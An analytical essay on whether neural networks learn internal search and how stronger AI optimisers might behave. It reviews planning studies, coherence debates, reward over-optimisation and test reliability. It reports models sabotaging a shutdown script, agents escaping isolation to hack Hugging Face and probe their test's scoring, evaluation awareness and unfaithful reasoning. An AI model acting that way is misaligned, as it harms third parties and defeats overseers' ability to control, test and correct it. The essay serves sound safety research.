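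A network that looks ahead may still not act on what it finds. For each layer of the chess network Leela, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move it would have played if it had stopped at that layer. In 8,648 puzzles, the correct move ranked first at an earlier layer, but Leela ended up choosing another. The look-ahead was working normally, but the last layers favoured safer play, usually replacing a sacrifice or an attack with a quiet move. In 97% of these puzzles, Leela's own evaluation was higher for the position after the correct move than for the position after the move it chose.

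Sandmann and colleagues tested this explanation by shifting the network's internal activity away from the pattern associated with the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the altered network solved 519 more but failed 129 that the network had previously solved. They also checked whether Leela's training had favoured the wrong moves, and found that the training target would have put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the correct move.

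Leela contains something like a search, but a collection of heuristics can override it, so the network doesn't reliably pick the action that the search rates best. Finding a search inside a more general system would likewise not be enough to predict what that system would do.

### Plans in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares in a warehouse. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve. Researchers have studied a network that learned the game by reinforcement learning, without a simulator or a built-in planning method. It has only 1.29 million parameters, and it carries its internal state from one step to the next.

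Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used probes to read planned moves from the network. Changing the activity that represented a plan also changed the network's behaviour. Taufeeque and colleagues did similar experiments on harder puzzles. Their probe predicted the direction of box movements 50 steps ahead with more than 90% accuracy. When they edited the activity for a single square so that the probe would read a different direction, the box went that way in 49.3% of cases. When they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without trapping a box, the figure rose to 82.5%.

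The trained network also sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduced its reward. During these circles, the accuracy of its plan improved about 60% faster than at other times. Forcing the network to wait for six steps at the start removed about three-quarters of the early circles, which suggests that it had mostly been using them to gain time for planning.

A follow-up paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), explains much of how the network builds a plan. It identifies 59 channels, each a grid of numbers laid over the board, that record which way a box or the player will move from each square. The plan grows forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path meets a wall, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, so another path can take over. If two paths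 conflict, the one with the stronger signal suppresses the other.

Erasing what the planning channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the rate of solved puzzles by 57.6%, while erasing the 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the planning channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the larger effect wasn't only due to there being more of them. The training puzzles all had 10 × 10 boards, but multiplying the weights that extend paths by 1.4 enabled the same method to solve a 40 × 40 puzzle.

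Whether this counts as search depends on the definition. The network, which plans only how to move boxes on a board, builds competing pieces of a plan and drops those that fail, much as a search algorithm would. But in 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that it held several complete plans at once and compared their values, and they concluded, with low confidence, that it didn't search in that sense. The extra thinking time it needed was also unrelated to how much work a standard search algorithm had to do on the same puzzle.

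### Rhymes chosen in advance

Chess and Sokoban reward planning unusually heavily, and the networks trained to play them do nothing else. Language models are closer to the systems people worry about. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) investigated how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. They found that the model had a candidate rhyme before it began the second line, rather than writing most of the line and then looking for one. Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* describes an example in which the first line ended with "grab it" and the model's activity already represented "rabbit" by the line break.

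To test whether the model used this information, the researchers suppressed the activity representing the planned word and added activity for a different one. According to *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), which tested the finding on other models, this change affected how the line ended only when the researchers made it at the line break, several words before the rhyme. This is good evidence that the model selected the word early. But it covers only one word in one line, and the sound of the first line greatly narrows the choice.

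Planning should also affect the words that lead up to the rhyme. *What's the plan?* (2026) describes a test of this. Researchers take a finished line, such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", remove its last word and the line before it, and ask the model to complete what is left. If the model often supplies a word with the original rhyme, even without the line that set it, the earlier words must have been leading up to that rhyme.

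*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) counts a model as planning only if its internal representation of a later word both causes it to write that word and shapes the words before it. For example, a model planning to write "accountant" must also write "an" rather than "a" because of that plan. In Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, this ability grew with size. When writing couplets, the models often identified a rhyme ahead of time, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

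A model can also have information about a rhyme without using it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) notes that earlier studies had found information suited to planning in some models, and sets a stricter test. A probe can show that the information is present, but researchers have to change the model's internal activity to find out whether it affects what the model writes. Conversely, *Planning or Improvisation?* warns that a method that looks for features that make the model write a rhyme word can miss a plan stored in another form.

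There is little evidence about longer plans inside language models. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) notes that studies of models as they run have mostly found short-term planning, even though training on text could in principle teach a model to plan whole sequences. None of these experiments looked inside the models that now do week-long tasks or help to prove famous conjectures. If planning keeps increasing with model size, those models may plan much further ahead than the ones studied.

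### Search through written reasoning

Today's strongest language models also do much of their searching in text. A chess network with 15 layers has 15 successive steps to work out a move. A language model runs its whole network again for each token (a word or part of a word) it writes, and it can read what it has already written. Over ten thousand tokens of reasoning, it therefore runs ten thousand times and can use the written results of earlier runs in later ones. Hubinger and colleagues predicted in 2019 that networks would be more likely to learn to search if they could save and recall intermediate results.

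Sandmann and colleagues describe a reasoning model as guiding a search through possible chains of thought. The model can try one approach, notice a contradiction, go back and try another. Tools extend the search, because an agent can test a step by running a program or submitting a proof to Lean. Claude's work on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which included 650 failed ideas, was a search of this kind.

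Whether the network itself searches therefore matters less in practice than it seemed to in 2019. Even a network that contained only stored responses could propose options, use software to test them and keep the best. The whole system would then be searching, and it might get round an obstacle that was absent from its training data.

It also means people can read part of the search. A log of an agent's work may list the options it tried, the test results and its stated reasons for abandoning each option. An engineer would need experiments like those on Leela to get comparable information from a single run of the network.

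But much of the search remains hidden. The log doesn't show why the network proposed those 650 ideas and not others, or why one looked promising enough to continue. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) discusses conflicting evidence about how much a model has worked out before it starts to write its reasoning. Some studies have found signs of internal planning at that stage, while other results make it unlikely that the model has already planned every step.

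Written reasoning can also be misleading, because it can look like a search for an answer that the model has already chosen. One reader of Anthropic's post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* compared the rhymes with a mathematical example in which Claude chose the final number first and then wrote steps that led to it.

The readable part might shrink, too. Developers reward reasoning that reaches a correct answer, which trains the model to produce similar reasoning more directly. Ruoss and colleagues compressed much of Stockfish's search into a network that picks a move without searching. If training does the same for other kinds of work, a model may eventually answer in a few words where it now needs pages of trial and error.

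### How to detect a general search

Researchers have shown that particular networks plan a few chess moves ahead, a route for moving boxes, or the end of a line of verse. They have not found a network that uses one general search across many kinds of problem to pursue one lasting objective, as the most worrying kind of learned optimiser would. A system with separate planning skills could still be very capable, but its behaviour in one field would be a poor guide to its objectives in another.

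An experiment could test whether a model runs one search for a single objective or has separate habits for each task. Researchers would take a model that handles unrelated tasks, such as repairing software, negotiating prices and scheduling deliveries, and look for internal activity that seemed to represent a common objective. They would then alter only that activity. If the model ran one search, its choices in every task should change to suit the new objective, while its skills and factual knowledge stayed the same. If it had separate habits, no single edit should redirect all of them.

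The researchers would also need to show that the model compares options. They could lower its internal rating of its top-rated plan and see whether it switched to the runner-up. They could then block that plan with an obstacle unlike any in its training and check whether it found another way to reach the same goal. To test whether the objective lasts, they would delete the model's context and saved notes, give it different instructions and repeat the measurements. An objective that came only from the original instructions should disappear.

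Random edits of the same strength would provide one control, since any large disturbance can change a model's behaviour. The researchers should also first test the method on a mixed set of models, some of which their colleagues have secretly trained to pursue a hidden objective. If the method couldn't identify those, failing to find a general search in an ordinary model would be very weak evidence that the model has none. Only the companies that own the strongest models could run the experiment on them or give others the access to do so.

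## What is known about how stronger optimisers would behave

Nobody has observed a general system far more capable than people, so forecasts of how one would behave have to come from theory or from weaker systems. Researchers can predict some things with reasonable confidence, such as that a stronger system would get more of whatever it aims at. They know much less about what it would aim at, how steadily it would pursue that aim, and whether tests on weaker systems would reveal either.

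### Predicting the result but not the moves

Yudkowsky's remark that Deep Blue's victory is easier to predict than its moves applies to any far more capable system. He argued that a weaker player cannot always predict Deep Blue's next move, because anyone who could do so could play as well as Deep Blue by making the predicted moves. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who popularised the idea of the singularity, had a similar difficulty as a writer, because an author cannot work out what a far more intelligent character would do.

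Predicting a chess engine's moves can be far harder than predicting its results. A spectator who can guess each move with 50% accuracy has about a one in a trillion chance of guessing all 40 of the engine's moves in a game. But if the engine is rated 400 points above its opponent, the same spectator can expect the engine to take about 91% of the points over many games.

The prediction that a chess engine will win relies on knowing that its goal is to win. If a system's goal is unknown, we can predict only that it will probably achieve that goal. Chess also has a fixed list of legal moves, so an engine can't add a piece to the board, whereas a software agent may find a security flaw that nobody knew existed. In a list of reasons for expecting disaster, published by MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, Yudkowsky argues that greater intelligence opens up options that weaker systems don't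 have.

Unpredictable methods are often harmless. Passengers don't need to predict a pilot's every correction, and can't, but they know the destination and that the pilot wants to land there safely.

### The dispute over utility maximisers

Yudkowsky argues that intelligence can serve practically any goal, a claim known as orthogonality. If so, knowing that a system is intelligent isn't enough to work out its goal. He also argues that systems with very different goals would share some reasons for action, which is known as instrumental convergence. For example, a machine that makes paperclips and a machine that proves theorems could both use more electricity and computing power, and neither could finish its work if someone switched it off. If he is right, people could predict part of a system's behaviour without knowing its goal, provided the system pursues that goal consistently enough to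 act on these reasons when it can.

The usual reason for expecting this consistency is the money-pump argument. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny to swap any fruit for one it prefers. It starts with an apple, pays to swap it for a cherry, then a banana, then an apple again, and ends up where it began, but three pence poorer. Similar arguments support the other conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, and an agent that meets all of them acts as a utility maximiser. Proponents conclude that capable agents will tend to become maximisers, because training, competition or the agents themselves will remove habits that waste resources.

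The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected in *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023) that no theorem shows that agents must maximise expected utility to avoid such losses. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes that an agent can compare any two options, either preferring one or being exactly indifferent, but people often can't. Someone may have no preference between a career in teaching and one in music, and still have none if the teaching job pays £100 more. If they were exactly indifferent, the extra £100 would make them prefer teaching.

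This person seems open to exploitation, because they might swap the teaching job with the extra £100 for a career in music, and later swap music for the teaching job without the £100. Thornley answers that they can protect themselves by never choosing an option that is worse than one they have already turned down. They then avoid the loss, although no utility function describes their preferences.

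John Wentworth and David Lorell replied that such an agent would often have reason to fill the gaps in its preferences. They compared it to a committee in which every member has a veto. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two proposals comes up. One would give the first member 3 points and take 1 from the second, and the other would do the reverse. The member who would lose a point vetoes the proposal, so both get nothing. If they agree before the toss to accept either proposal, each gains 1 point on average. The committee then acts as if it were maximising the members' total.

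The reply identifies a real advantage of complete preferences, but an agent gets it only if it foresees such choices and can commit itself in advance. Training also may not produce complete preferences just because they are advantageous. This matters because Thornley has proposed making agents safer by leaving gaps in their preferences, training them to have no preference between being shut down earlier and later. If capable agents fill in these gaps, this protection may not last.

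Grace doubts that an inconsistent system would become more consistent by repairing itself. She imagines one that prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, and prefers oranges to pears and pears to apples. It notices that it treats oranges inconsistently and decides to value them the same as pears, but its preferences are still circular. She also describes a robot made of an enormous number of reflexes, such as "if in the hallway, move north", that reliably tidies a house. Nothing in such a robot would push it to become a better maximiser or to look for new ways to keep the house tidy. She calls systems that push towards a goal without maximising anything "pseudo-agents", and thinks customers may prefer them if true maximisers are hard to use safely.

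### How consistent language models are

Researchers can use language models to partly test the claim that more capable systems are more consistent. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, made models choose between pairs of outcomes thousands of times, then looked for a numerical value for each outcome that would explain the choices. Such values fitted the choices of larger models better, which suggests that consistency grows with scale. Some of the preferences were alarming, including cases where a model valued AI systems above people.

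A model forced to choose between options can appear to have preferences when it has none. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) point out that an indifferent model still has to name one of the options, so trivial associations may decide its answer. They describe an earlier test in which GPT-4o chose a neutral option in every comparison once researchers offered one.

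Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether models' choices changed as they should when the options were varied. A model that picks A over B should also pick an improved version of A over B, but models at every level of ability often did not. They were less inconsistent when they had time to reason. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work for what they claimed to want. They promised models highly valued outcomes in return for better essays, translations and other writing, and a panel of AI judges graded the work without knowing what had been offered. Zhou and Ackerman concluded that consistent choices in a questionnaire are not evidence that the preferences affect behaviour elsewhere.

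*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports models' choices between investments with different expected returns and levels of risk. The results are more favourable to the idea of stable preferences, and broadly support treating the models as agents whose preferences can be measured. It may be easier for a model to be consistent about return and risk than about human lives or political outcomes, because return and risk are two numbers that it can easily trade off.

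#### The "Hot Mess" study

Rather than ask what models prefer, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, examined how they fail. A system that consistently makes the same mistake may be pursuing the wrong goal, whereas one that makes a different mistake each time probably isn't pursuing any goal when it fails. They separated the two with a standard formula:

error = bias² + variance

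Bias is the consistent part of the error and variance is the random part. Suppose a bathroom scale shows 3 kg too much half the time and 1 kg too little the other half. On average it shows 1 kg too much, so the squared bias is 1. Each reading is 2 kg away from that average, so the variance is 4. They add up to 5, the average of the squared errors (9 and 1). Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of this total "error-incoherence", which here is 4/5, or 80%.

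The researchers usually collected at least 30 attempts at each task. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, and the models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese Qwen family. When the models reasoned longer or took more actions, a larger share of their errors was random. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but a larger share of their errors was random.

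As Qwen models grew, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and more random on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate an optimiser moving step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, which the researchers took to mean that the networks learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

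Hägele and colleagues concluded that failures of advanced AI may resemble industrial accidents more than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. In a blog post about the research, quoted in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. Their tasks had clear right answers, however, and if developers reward the wrong thing, Hägele and colleagues expect consistent errors to dominate as systems become more capable.

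#### Objections to the study

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the random share of a system's error doesn't measure how large the error is. A system that almost never fails can have a random share close to 100% and still pursue a harmful goal very effectively. The critique also says that consistency stayed the same or increased with model size in most of the experiments. The "Hot Mess" researchers replied that "coherence" was a confusing name for what they had measured, and agreed that some of their writing had overstated what the measurement meant for superintelligence.

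Another objection in the critique was that the paper assumed away deceptive systems. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's co-authors, answered that a deceptive system would count as biased, because it would consistently bring about an outcome that nobody wanted. That is right if the test detects that outcome, but a system that answered correctly in the test and misbehaved elsewhere would add nothing to either kind of measured error.

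*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that long arguments can make more of the possible answers look plausible than short ones can. If so, the finding about longer reasoning might reflect the questions rather than the models.

Graham and colleagues found a more serious problem with the results on size. In the multiple-choice tests, the measure of incoherence is roughly the number of times a model departs from its own most common answer, divided by the number of times it is wrong. Suppose a weak model and a strong model each answer two questions ten times. The weak model gets one question right six times and gives the same wrong answer to the other every time. It departs from its usual answers 4 times and is wrong 14 times, so it scores 0.29. The strong model gets each question right nine times. It departs from its usual answers twice and is wrong only those two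 times, so it gets the maximum score of 1. The strong model therefore counts as much less coherent, even though its answers vary less.

Graham and colleagues reanalysed the data with four ordinary measures of consistency and found that the largest model was more consistent than the smallest in all three families they examined, even on the hardest questions. The claim that larger models are less coherent therefore looks weak. The finding about longer reasoning is harder to dismiss on these grounds, because the flaw in the original measure mostly raises the scores of accurate models, and models are less accurate on questions that need more reasoning.

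In one test, models answered each of 175 questions 20 times. The questions were ones where a contradiction would be hard to excuse, such as whether it is fine to drive after four beers. Leading models took the equivalent of only 1.06 incompatible positions per question, while a version of GPT-4.1 retrained to write insecure code took about 2.4. Researchers often use such retrained models as stand-ins for misaligned AI. One of them, trained on facts that match Adolf Hitler's life, was as likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked "Who am I?" as when the user asked who the model was. If the stand-ins are this incoherent, they are a poor guide to how a capable system with a settled bad goal would act.

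### When more optimisation gives worse results

Developers usually train a model to score well on a stand-in for what they want, such as a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer. Optimising for the stand-in improves the real results up to a point, after which it can make them worse. This is a form of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

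Gao and colleagues studied this without paying people for huge numbers of judgements. They let a large reward model play the part of human judges and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller models, the stand-ins, to predict its preferences, and then picked the best of n answers according to a stand-in. The true reward followed this law:

R = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far selection has moved the model from its ordinary behaviour. α sets how quickly the true reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. If α is 1 and β is 0.1, the true reward peaks at d = 5 and returns to zero at d = 10, the same as with no selection.

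| Answers to choose from | KL divergence, in nats | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| About 200 billion | 25 | 5 | 2.5 |
| About 7 × 10⁴³ | 100 | 10 | 0 |

With these values, nobody could draw enough answers to reach the peak. A less reliable stand-in has a larger β. If β is 0.25, the peak comes at d = 2, or about the best of 150 answers, and searching through more answers lowers the true reward. Reinforcement learning moves a model much further from its starting point than best-of-n sampling does. The true reward then follows a slightly different formula, R = d(α − β log d), but it still rises and then falls.

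Gao and colleagues give two main reasons why a stand-in fails. The first is random error. Picking the highest-scoring answer partly selects for answers the stand-in has overrated by chance, so the true reward rises more slowly than the score. Under simple assumptions, this error alone never makes the true reward fall. The second is that strong selection finds answers unlike any in the stand-in's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the stand-in may give the highest score to an answer too long for anyone to want to read.

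Gao and colleagues proposed the law after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on up to 60,000 and found that it still held. They also warned against extrapolating it to much more capable systems, which might deliberately manipulate the stand-in in a way that none of the models they studied could.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) extended the law to training methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. They found the same rise and fall, and the formula for reinforcement learning fitted it well. Correcting for a bias towards long answers did not solve the problem.

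Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the result depends on the amount of preference data. The best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to:

√(min(log M, K))

M is the number of comparisons used to train the stand-in, and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. The smaller of log M and K limits the achievable gain, so further optimisation brings no benefit once K exceeds log M. If the data sets the limit, going from a thousand to a million comparisons raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. Experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons closely matched the predicted dependence on data, although a model again replaced the human judges. Aouad and colleagues also cite methods that reduce over-optimisation, such as combining several reward models or scoring uncertain answers lower.

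Developers can use these laws to decide when to stop optimising. But they predict only the average quality of the results, so a predicted fall in true reward could mean tedious answers or an agent that fakes its test results.

### Why tests may mislead

Developers also test systems to learn how they will behave, but a system that recognises a test may behave differently in ordinary use. Joe Needham and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) that leading models could often tell test conversations from real ones. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test conversation as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Good behaviour in a test that a model can recognise is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, though recognising a test doesn't mean that the model will try to deceive its testers.

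Tests can also make a system look worse than it is. Graham and colleagues describe experiments in which models sabotaged a shutdown script so they could finish a series of problems. This looked like self-preservation, but most of the resistance disappeared when other researchers made it clear that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the work.

Rare behaviour is hard to find even if a system never recognises a test. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 tasks, a developer who runs 1,000 tests has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. In a service that handles a million similar tasks a day, the behaviour would occur about 100 times a day.

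Reading a model's written reasoning helps researchers understand its behaviour, but the reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions. When a hint influenced Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Researchers can instead examine internal activity, as in studies of planning, but much of it remains unexplained. When Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku produced its answers, their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

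#### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is unusually informative because it was real and involved very capable agents. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but they found a way to exchange messages, and hundreds of them helped break into Hugging Face's systems. METR investigated what the agents did and wrote during the attack, and concluded that they seemed to be trying to understand how the test's scoring worked more than to steal the answers.

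If METR is right, the agents' motive was close to what training rewards, which is getting a good score. That fits the research on stand-in goals better than it fits a hidden plan to seize power. The attack is also hard to describe as a hot mess, since so many agents worked towards a shared end. But the incident doesn't show that they had a goal that would have outlasted the test. METR's account of their motives also relies partly on what the agents wrote, which may be incomplete.

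The incident resembles the chess example. Someone who knew how developers train such agents might have predicted that the agents would take an interest in the scoring system, but would have found it much harder to predict that they would attack another company to learn about it.

### Whether ignorance is a reason to expect disaster

Because it is uncertain how a powerful system would behave, it is also uncertain whether it would cause a disaster. Grace argues that the pressure on systems to pursue goals has some finite strength, and that a disaster would require some minimum degree of goal-directedness. Nobody has measured either, so she writes that it is unclear whether the pressure would lead to disaster within any particular time.

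She also does not accept that a small error in an AI's values must be catastrophic, because people's values differ and a future shaped by someone else's may still be good. She compares learning values to learning what faces look like. An AI trained on photographs almost never leaves out the nose, although a person describing a face from memory might forget it.

The over-optimisation results expose a weakness in the comparison with faces. An image generator produces typical faces, while an optimiser looks for whatever scores highest. Gao and colleagues' stand-ins were useful guides to ordinary answers but failed when selection moved towards extreme ones. Similarly, an AI might understand human values well in familiar situations and still choose something terrible when it searches far beyond them.

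Yudkowsky is far more confident than Grace. He thinks that a powerful AI built with present techniques would kill everyone with a probability close to 1. He would say that we can predict this without predicting the AI's actions, just as we can predict a loss at chess without predicting the moves. But in chess we know that the opponent wants to win. His forecast relies on instrumental convergence in place of that knowledge, so it requires systems that pursue their goals consistently enough to gather resources and resist interference. The evidence about consistency is too mixed to justify a probability close to 1, or one close to 0, since developers are working hard to make agents that pursue goals reliably through long tasks.

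Yudkowsky also argues that developers may not be able to learn from failures as engineers normally do, because a failure could kill everyone. They must train a system in situations where its mistakes are survivable, then hope that it stays safe in situations where they are not. He expects some problems to appear only in the second kind of situation. For instance, a system has no reason to pretend to be harmless until it is capable enough to understand that pretending would help. This argument is a good reason for caution even if the chance of disaster is modest, but it doesn't show that the chance is high.

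### What would make forecasts trustworthy

The most convincing evidence would be a record of successful advance predictions. Before a developer finished training a new model, forecasters who had studied the previous ones could record how often they expected it to exceed its permissions, misreport its results or resist correction. Independent testers would then measure those rates on tasks that neither the forecasters nor the developer had seen. The forecasts would have to be more accurate than assuming the new model will behave like the last one. They would be stronger evidence if they also held across a large jump in ability, as Gao and colleagues' law did between 1,000 and 60,000 answers.

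Developers would also need to show that behaviour in tests matches behaviour in ordinary use. They could compare the rate of misconduct in tests with the rate in a random sample of real work. If researchers could find the internal activity that represents being tested, they could suppress it and see whether the model behaved worse. If its behaviour stayed the same, and random changes of the same strength to its internal activity also made no difference, its good behaviour in tests would be better evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

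Studies of models' preferences would be more useful if they tested the same preferences in both questionnaires and real tasks, where acting on a preference meant giving something up. If a model's choices in one setting predicted what it did in others, and the predictions were better for larger models, there would be a much better case for treating stronger systems as utility maximisers. If the predictions stayed poor as models became more capable, Grace's pseudo-agents would seem a more accurate description.

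For over-optimisation, researchers would need to repeat the experiments with people's considered judgements instead of a model's scores, and with agents that work for days instead of models that write single answers. They would also need to record the kind of failure, because a law that predicted when agents begin to tamper with their own scoring would be more useful for safety than one that predicted only a lower average score.

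All these forecasts would still have to extend from systems people can control to systems they might not be able to control. A good forecasting record would justify more trust in forecasts for a system slightly more capable than those already tested. It would justify much less trust if AI-assisted research produced a very large jump in capability, because forecasters could not have checked their methods on systems in between.
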